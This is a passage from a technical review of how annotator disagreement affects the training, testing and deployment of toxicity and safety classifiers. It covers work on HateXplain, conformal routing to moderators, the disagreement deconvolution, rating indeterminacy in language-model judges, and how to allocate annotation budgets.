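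The version with learned weights estimates how much to trust each annotator on each text. It chooses the weights so that the resulting classifier does well on the group where it performs worst, measured on 1,000 items with trusted labels. A classifier trained only on those 1,000 items did better on responses than one trained on majority votes for 28,194 items, so the trusted labels may account for much of the method's lead.

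Cheng and colleagues also assume that every item has one correct label and that at least one annotator gave it. They use soft labels to reduce noise, and their results don't show whether soft labels represent minority opinions better.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Muhumuza and colleagues tested three of these approaches on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. The researchers trained one BERT model on the majority labels, one on soft labels, and one with a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. They averaged the third model's heads to get a single answer. All figures in the table are percentages.

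| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4 | 46.2 | 24.5 |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hate-or-offensive dispute | 71.0 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

The majority-label and soft-label models each lost about 22 points on disputed posts, and the model with heads lost 28. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change to training can fix the problem, and that developers should change how they collect labels, for example by replacing the three categories with a scale from 1 to 5.

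However, they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the majority label, even on disputed posts, and no model could have scored very high on that test. Suppose a share s of all annotators would call a post hate speech and the rest would call it offensive. If three of them split two to one, the chance that "hate speech" has the two votes is

3s²(1 − s) / [3s²(1 − s) + 3s(1 − s)²] = s

When s is 0.6, even a model that perfectly predicts the whole population's opinion matches the majority label on only 60% of these disputed posts. If s were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best possible accuracy on disputed posts would be about 69%. Much of the 22-point drop therefore comes from the test labels, which depend on the three people who happened to vote. Soft labels are meant to improve the predicted shares, which accuracy does not measure.

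The model with heads predicted the middle category less often. The published figures imply that its accuracy on disputed posts with a "normal" majority was about 71%, compared with 57% for the majority-label model. Averaging the heads' predictions may explain the shift. If strict heads predict "hate speech" and lenient ones predict "normal", the middle label can score lower than the others even when it is the best compromise. Some heads also had few training examples.

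On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Many sites would remove both kinds, so these disputes would not affect their decisions. Cheng and colleagues merged the two categories into "toxic" when they used the same dataset.

Muhumuza and colleagues also looked for signs that annotators had misread the posts. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about hate and offence, more than half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Careless reading is therefore unlikely to explain most of these disagreements. But two people who highlight the same slur may disagree because one of them misunderstood the definition of hate speech or because their values differ, and the highlights don't show which.

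### Whether a classifier's doubt matches people's

Developers would like a classifier to be unsure about items people disagree on, but training on single preferences doesn't guarantee this. *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, reported that standard reward models fail to distinguish replies that annotators preferred unanimously from replies that only a majority preferred.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found a similar failure in a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. He ran it on 142,658 reader comments from Civil Comments and treated outputs near 0.5 as uncertain. The model's uncertainty had a correlation of −0.04 with human disagreement, so the two were essentially unrelated, although Yadav warns that confidence can even run opposite to disagreement. The model's uncertainty was also no better than guessing at identifying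 the quarter of comments that divided annotators most. When the model gave a comment a 97% probability of being toxic, on average only 49% of annotators had called it toxic.

Other classifiers did better. Yadav scored them by how often a highly disputed comment gets a less certain output than another comment, where guessing would score 50%. A simple word-counting classifier scored 70%, even though it was trained only on majority labels. This fits the argument above that majority labels keep a trace of disagreement across similar texts. On a smaller set of 435 comments, the commercial model scored 56%, Perspective API 75%, and Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, 77%. However, Perspective API and Detoxify were both trained on Civil Comments, so their training data may have included the test comments.

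Yadav also got a better signal from the commercial model by asking it separately whether each comment was an insult, a threat, obscene and so on, then averaging its uncertainty over six such questions. This raised the score on the full set from 46% to 75%. Questions about sarcasm and coded language did not help, and the method scored only 52% on a hate-speech dataset from another source. A developer would have to check the method on their own data before relying on it.

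*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for four open language models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. On four moderation datasets, all four models became less certain as annotators disagreed more. But when the models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones.

A predicted label that no annotator gave isn't necessarily wrong. The annotators used four- or five-point scales, and most posts in three of the datasets had only about six ratings. If one annotator gives a post 1 and everyone else gives it 3, a model's answer of 2 matches nobody's rating but may be a fair summary.

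### Sending disputed comments to people

A site can have moderators review disputed comments instead of letting the classifier decide every case. Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a model for this purpose that predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. They define disagreement as 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the share of annotators who call the comment toxic. This is 0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even split and 0.8 for the voting comment.

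They then use conformal prediction, which measures a model's typical errors on labelled comments that it did not train on. For the toxicity output, the procedure is:

1. For each of these comments, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the recorded label.
2. Find the value that 90% of the results do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. For a new comment, keep every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.
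4. If both labels remain, send the comment to a moderator.

A comment with a toxicity score of 0.6 keeps both labels and goes to a moderator, while one with a score of 0.7 keeps only "toxic". If new comments resemble the old ones, the remaining labels include the recorded one about 90% of the time.

The rule can fail on ordinary traffic, where most comments are harmless. If the classifier is right on more than 90% of comments, the value in step 2 falls below 0.5. If that value is 0.4, for example, a label needs a probability of 0.6 to stay. A comment that scores 0.55 then keeps neither label, and a system that sends moderators only comments with two labels would miss it. Villate-Castillo and colleagues did not face this problem because they tested on comments with at least ten annotators, a much more toxic sample. A site could avoid the problem by also sending moderators the comments that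 keep no label.

The disagreement output comes with a range instead of a set of labels. Moderators set a limit on how much disagreement they will leave to the classifier, and a comment goes to them if the top of its range is above that limit. In the experiments, many ranges were about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so the range for a comment with a predicted disagreement of 0.5 could extend above a limit of 0.8.

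Such wide ranges create a lot of extra work. When set to catch 85% of the comments above the limit, most versions of the system also flagged 56–65% of the comments below it. Predicting disagreement alongside toxicity raised the toxicity classifier's F1 only slightly, from 71.6 to 72.5 at best. With or without the disagreement output, the classifier would have mislabeled about 41% of the comments that the system sent to moderators because it could not rule out either label.

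### Disputed comments and costly mistakes

The comments that divide people most are not always the ones where a moderator saves the site most. Yadav gives an example in which leaving a toxic comment up costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1, and a review costs 0.5. If a share s of people consider a comment toxic, and the site treats s as the probability that it is toxic, then

- leaving it up costs 5s on average
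- removing it costs 1 − s on average

A review is worthwhile only if both automatic actions have an expected loss above 0.5, so s has to be between 0.1 and 0.5. A review helps most when s is 1/6, where either automatic action has an expected loss of 0.83. For a comment that splits people evenly, removal and review both have an expected loss of 0.5, so a review gains the site nothing.

Yadav's experiment showed the same pattern. After he corrected the commercial model's probabilities, choosing the comments with probabilities closest to 1/6 for review lowered the total cost. Choosing those closest to 0.5 was slightly worse than choosing at random.

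This calculation assumes that a review settles the matter. If people are evenly split because their values differ, the moderator's decision is one more opinion, although it may be a more careful one. A site that wants a person to consider contested political or religious comments before they are removed has a reason to review them even if this saves no money.

### A filter still has to choose

A classifier may correctly predict that 60% of people would call the voting comment toxic, but the site still has to keep the comment or remove it. If it removes everything above 0.5, the majority of its annotator pool decides. With no moderators and Yadav's error penalties, it would remove everything above 1/6, so a comment could disappear even though almost five in six people find it acceptable. The cut-off depends on how bad the site considers a missed harm compared with a wrongful removal, and on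 who is in the pool, so the votes can't determine it.

A jury makes the second choice visible, because somebody has to write down the panel's make-up, but it doesn't show which panel is right. Sending the comment to a moderator leaves the choice to that person. If the site picks the moderator at random from the same pool, the comment has a 60% chance of removal. Lai and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to the reviewers whose judgements the model is least likely to reproduce, which would give those reviewers the final say.

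Some sites could predict what each reader would object to and hide only that, which avoids making one decision for all readers. This may work for rude comments, but it does not work for instructions for making poison, because the people at risk are not the ones reading the reply.

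## Testing a classifier when the test labels are disputed

A site has to take one action even on a disputed comment, so its developer needs to know how many people would agree with the classifier's verdicts. Testing against majority labels doesn't measure that.

Suppose annotators split 95 to 5 on half of the comments in a test set and 60 to 40 on the other half. A classifier that always predicts the majority label scores 100% against majority labels. But it matches 95% of individual annotators' labels on the first half and 60% on the second, or 77.5% overall.

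Even the 100% score depends on the developer knowing what most people think of each comment, and the majority vote of a few annotators often differs from that. On the same comments, the same classifier would score 77.5% if each label came from one annotator, 84% if it came from a majority vote of five, and 92% if it came from a majority vote of 25.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Some of the missing 22.5% may be slips such as misclicks, and the classifier shouldn't lose credit for disagreeing with those. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes removing slips from the test, while keeping differences of opinion, by scoring a classifier against each annotator's primary label. This is the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering earlier answers.

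The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how often people depart from their usual answer. If this happens with probability f each time, two answers from the same person differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Some datasets contain repeated labels, so the developer can measure r and solve for f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Work out what share s of annotators has "toxic" as their primary label. If a share v voted "toxic", then v = (1 − f)s + f(1 − s), which gives s = (v − f) / (1 − 2f).
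3. Draw at least ten labels per item from these shares, and compare the classifier's verdict with each of them.

The researchers applied this method to the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, the competition version of Civil Comments, which includes about 100,000 repeated labels. On comments that 55–60% of annotators had called toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.18. If six out of ten annotators called such a comment toxic, the method estimates that about 65% of all annotators stably hold that view. The correction always moves a split away from 50–50. If f is larger than the minority's share of the votes, the method treats every minority vote as a slip.

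When a dataset has no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues use a model to predict each annotator's votes from those of similar annotators, then estimate f from the model's errors.

### What happened to the Jigsaw scores

Researchers had mostly reported Jigsaw results as ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best published model had reached 0.95 against the aggregated labels.

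Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary classifier that predicts every aggregated label correctly. Its ROC AUC against primary labels was only 0.73. It caught 49% of the "toxic" judgements, so about half of those judgements were about comments the majority had labelled non-toxic. The ROC AUC of a real model from the competition fell from 0.973 against aggregated labels to 0.726 against primary labels. On other tasks, the imaginary classifier's accuracy was 62.6% for the credibility of news articles, 79.5% for adult content, 91.1% for photographs of objects and 99.7% for the meanings of ambiguous words.

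The real model's figures reflect the systems of that time, but the 0.73 depends only on the labels and the method, so better models have not changed it. It rose to 0.81 when the researchers estimated f from predicted votes instead of repeated labels.

The paper describes the perfect predictor's scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is true for accuracy but not for ROC AUC. ROC AUC measures how well a classifier ranks comments. The perfect predictor outputs only toxic or not toxic, so it ranks a comment that 60% of people object to the same as one that 95% object to. In the 77.5% example, if the majority finds half of the comments of each kind toxic, a classifier that outputs the majority label has a ROC AUC of 0.775 against individual judgements, while one that outputs the share of people who object reaches 0.86. Part of the fall from 0.95 to 0.73 may therefore come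 from replacing graded scores with yes-or-no verdicts.

Another check of the method used 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking that person's most common answer as the primary label. It compared the perfect predictor's score against these labels with its score against one random answer per person. The method closed 27% of the gap between the two scores for accuracy and 36% for ROC AUC, so it removed only some of the slips.

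The method also counts an annotator's consistent misreading of the task as an opinion the classifier should match.

### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other depends on what it has to predict, though researchers often claim that it cannot. Suppose every comment has an intended label, and each annotator independently gives that label 80% of the time. The table shows how often another annotator, and a model that always gives the intended label, would match each of three targets.

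| Target | Another annotator | A model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 68% | 80% |
| The majority vote of five annotators | 77% | 94% |
| The intended label | 80% | 100% |

The model scores above the 68% agreement between annotators on every target, because an error by either annotator can make the two disagree, and the model makes no such errors.

The claim also fails when there is no intended label. If a share s of people call a comment toxic, two random people agree about it with probability s² + (1 − s)². This is a weighted average of s and 1 − s, so it can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the share that agrees with the majority. In the 77.5% example, two random people agree on 71% of comments, but a model that doesn't know whose label it has to predict can be right up to 77.5% of the time. A model that knows who the annotator is could do better,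 limited by how consistently that person labels.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested the claim with simulations. Each item was a number x, and two simulated annotators each marked it positive with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items and all 100 test items. A logistic regression trained on the combined labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators' test labels, while the annotators had an F1 of 0.58 against each other. The gap in Cohen's kappa was larger, with about 0.35 for the model against the annotators and 0.16 for the annotators against each other.

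These annotators were very noisy and used the same standard, so Richie and colleagues also tried more consistent annotators and ones with different thresholds. The model still did better than the annotators' agreement under a broad range of conditions. It could fall below that level when it lacked information the annotators had. In some runs, annotators used a second variable that the model wasn't given, and if this variable mattered enough, they agreed with each other more than the model agreed with them. A comment classifier has the same disadvantage when it hasn't learned to recognise a slur that every annotator recognises.

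Low agreement is still a warning. Across the first set of simulations, the model's score and the annotators' agreement had a correlation of 0.48.

The ceiling claim still appears in recent work. *SelvaMask* (2026), which trains a model to outline tree crowns in tropical forests, concludes that the model has reached the "human-consensus ceiling" and that its remaining errors are mostly differences of interpretation. Yet the model's scores were often higher than the agreement between pairs of experts. Matching that agreement also doesn't show that the remaining errors are harmless. In the 80% example, a model that agreed with annotators 68% of the time could be wrong about a fifth of all comments, as a single annotator would be.

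### How wrong test labels can reverse a ranking

Developers mostly use test scores to choose between classifiers, so it matters whether wrong labels change the ranking. On average, random errors don't change it. If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, a classifier with a true accuracy of a scores 0.2 + 0.6a. Two classifiers with true accuracies of 94% and 89% would then score about 76.4% and 73.4%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, which makes the worse classifier more likely to score higher by chance.

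Label errors that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful requests disguised as fiction. Annotators marked 60 of those 100 safe and labelled everything else correctly. Classifier A catches most of the disguised requests and classifier B catches few, and each catches the same share of the 60 mislabelled requests as of the other 40.

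| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests caught, out of 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Mistakes on the other 900 prompts | 50 | 30 |
| Accuracy against the intended labels | 94.0% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy against the recorded labels | 89.2% | 92.6% |

Classifier A catches 54 of the 60 harmful requests that annotators missed, and the test counts each of them as a false alarm. Although only 6% of the labels are wrong, they make B appear more than three points better than A. If B had learned from the same annotators and caught only requests that they caught, it would score 95.0%.

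When two classifiers give the same verdict on a prompt, it adds equally to both scores. A developer who only needs to know which classifier is better can therefore ask experts to relabel just the prompts on which the two differ.

### When more than one answer is defensible

The disagreement deconvolution assumes that each person has one usual answer, and that it is the only right one for them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that some people might accept either label. For example, an annotator might consider "What a pathetic take" toxic if the policy covers rudeness and fine if it covers only abuse. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They study language models that judge other systems' outputs, and a model that judges toxicity does the same job as a safety classifier.

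Most annotation is forced-choice, meaning annotators must pick one answer. They could instead tick every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a response set. Suppose that for one comment, 30% of people would tick only "toxic", 40% only "not toxic" and 30% both. If those who would tick both are equally likely to choose either when forced, 45% of the forced choices will be "toxic". A second comment would get the same result if 45% of people would tick only "toxic" and 55% only "not toxic". But 60% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer for the first comment, compared with 45% for the second. If a site's policy is to remove any comment for which at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, it should remove only the first.

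Forcing a single answer can also make a judge appear to disagree with human raters when their answers would otherwise match. Suppose the judge and all the raters would tick both "toxic" and "not toxic" if allowed. If each must pick one, and the raters pick "not toxic" while the judge picks "toxic", the measured agreement is zero.

Guerdan and colleagues ran experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The judges that looked best on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though the typical gap was smaller.

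The size of the effect can depend on assumptions. Civil Comments contains only forced choices, so in an early analysis of it, researchers had to assume how many annotators who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then calculated how often each judge's decision to keep or remove a comment would match people's decisions.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
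|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Mistral Small's figures are consistent with a judge that flags nearly everything. As the assumed share rises, more comments count as toxic, until such a judge is always right. So we can't tell which of these two judges is better without asking annotators which answers they would accept.

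Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if annotators have instructions for items where several answers seem reasonable. It is enough to add a "maybe" option and instruct annotators to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible. In their simulations, one rating per item on a task like this was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on an ordinary forced-choice task.

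### Scoring the predicted shares

A developer can also test how well a classifier predicts the way annotators split, by comparing its output with their votes. The simplest measure is the average difference between the predicted and actual shares. In the 77.5% example, a classifier that outputs 0.95 and 0.60 for the majority label has an average error of zero. One that always outputs 0.99 has an average error of 0.215, although both score 100% against majority labels.

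KL divergence, which some developers use in training, can also serve as a test measure. It becomes infinite if a classifier gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Its value also depends on which distribution comes first. In the Civil Comments analysis, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored best in one direction and Mistral Small in the other. Jensen–Shannon distance avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

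These measures need many annotators per item. If 60% of people consider a comment toxic and three of them vote, the recorded share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A classifier that outputs exactly 0.60 will still have an average error of 0.23. With 40 annotators, the error falls to about 0.06.

Gordon and colleagues object that a classifier can score perfectly on such a measure and still lead to unpopular decisions, since a site that removes the comment displeases 40% of people. A developer whose system acts on a cut-off therefore also needs to test the resulting decisions.

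### More comments or more annotators

Suppose a developer can pay for 1,000 test labels. With N comments and K annotators for each, and different annotators for every comment, the variance of the measured agreement between people and the classifier is

V₁/N + V₂/(NK)

Here V₁ is how much agreement varies from comment to comment, and V₂ is how much it varies between annotators of the same comment. The budget fixes NK, so the second term is constant, and the first is smallest with one annotator per comment. In the 77.5% example, the standard error is 1.3 points for 1,000 comments with 1 label each, 2.1 points for 100 comments with 10 each, and 5.7 points for 10 comments with 100 each.

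*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion from data. System rankings were consistently more stable when n documents had one rating each than when n/2 documents had two ratings each.

Other work favours more annotators. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 responses per item can make comparisons between models more reproducible. Pandita, Welty and colleagues extended this work in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) to account for people who label many items. A strict annotator who labels every item shifts all the results in the same direction, so their labels carry less information than the same number from different people.

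The researchers simulated a comparison between two models by resampling real annotations. Model A's answers were drawn from the annotators' own, and so were model B's, but with 30% of them randomly changed. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of labels needed to show that A was better at the 5% significance level. They tried nine totals, from 100 to 50,000 labels, with up to 100 annotators per item. The table gives results for DICES-350, whose annotators all labelled every conversation, and for a set of social media comments that annotators had labelled in batches of 20.

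| Dataset | Measure | Labels needed | Annotators per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Accuracy on majority labels | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
| DICES-350 | Average error in the shares | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Social media comments | Accuracy on majority labels | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Social media comments | Average error in the shares | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

The best way to divide the budget depends on the measure. Comparing shares needed fewer labels than comparing majority labels in both datasets, but more annotators per item on the social media comments and on DICES-350. Ignoring who labelled what made the simulation underestimate how many labels the test needs. When it drew annotators for each social media comment separately, instead of keeping the batches together, 500 labels seemed to be enough when the measure was accuracy.

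Pandita and colleagues recommend more annotators per item and measures based on shares. Their simulation favours this advice because the random changes made model B equally worse on every kind of item, so a few items were enough to reveal the difference. Real classifiers often differ on particular kinds of text, such as disguised requests, and a sample of ten conversations may not include any, even if 100 annotators label each conversation.

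The third row's figure of one annotator may also be due to the data. When the researchers kept only five of the DICES annotators, the results resembled those for the social media comments, which suggests that the size of the original pool matters. With a small pool, researchers can't measure the effect of adding more annotators than it contains.

A developer who needs both kinds of information could split the labeling budget, collecting one label on each of many comments to measure overall agreement and 20 or more on each comment in a smaller random sample to measure how annotators divide. Both parts should use many annotators, since 1,000 labels from five annotators still represent only five people's views.

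### What to report

A single overall score can't distinguish a classifier that fails on clear threats from one that fails only on comments that divide people. Developers should therefore report scores by level of disagreement, together with the highest agreement that any single verdict could achieve. For an invented classifier, the report might look like this:

| Size of the majority | Share of test items | Matches majority label | Agrees with individuals | Highest possible agreement |
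|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 70% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| 70–90% | 20% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 50–70% | 10% | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| All items | 100% | 89% | 84% | 90% |

In this example, the classifier is weakest on the most disputed comments, but even a perfect classifier could agree with only 60% of people on those comments. It also gets 4% of the clear cases wrong. These mistakes make up about a quarter of its errors against majority labels, and they deserve attention first because nearly everyone would object to them.

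Sorting items this way requires enough votes on each item. Three annotators will all agree 28% of the time on a comment that divides people 60 to 40, so the top row of a table based on three votes would contain many disputed comments.

Developers should also compare the classifier's verdicts with each group of annotators separately, because an average can hide a classifier that works for most people but regularly fails a minority. Average agreement with a group's members is a better measure than agreement with the group's majority vote, which can easily flip by chance when the group is small. The report should give the number of people in each group and a margin of error that accounts for the sampling of both people and items. Pandita and colleagues leave for future work the question of how many annotators and items such comparisons need.

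Neither breakdown can reveal a mistake that nearly all the annotators share. To find those mistakes, the developer needs careful reviewers to decide the correct labels for a subset of the test set, with the full policy, the surrounding conversation and enough time. The reviewers should not see the original labels or the classifier's predictions, and at least some of them should know the dialects and coded language that ordinary annotators may miss. Part of the subset should be a random sample, so that the developer can estimate how many test labels are wrong. The rest should come from difficult categories, such as disguised requests. The developer should score the classifier separately on each part.

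Reviewers will not settle every case. If they agree on what the policy requires, the item has an intended label, and the classifier's output can be marked right or wrong. If they still disagree after discussing it, forcing them to choose would only replace the crowd's split with a split among fewer people, so the developer should leave the item out of the accuracy score and report how many items were left out this way.
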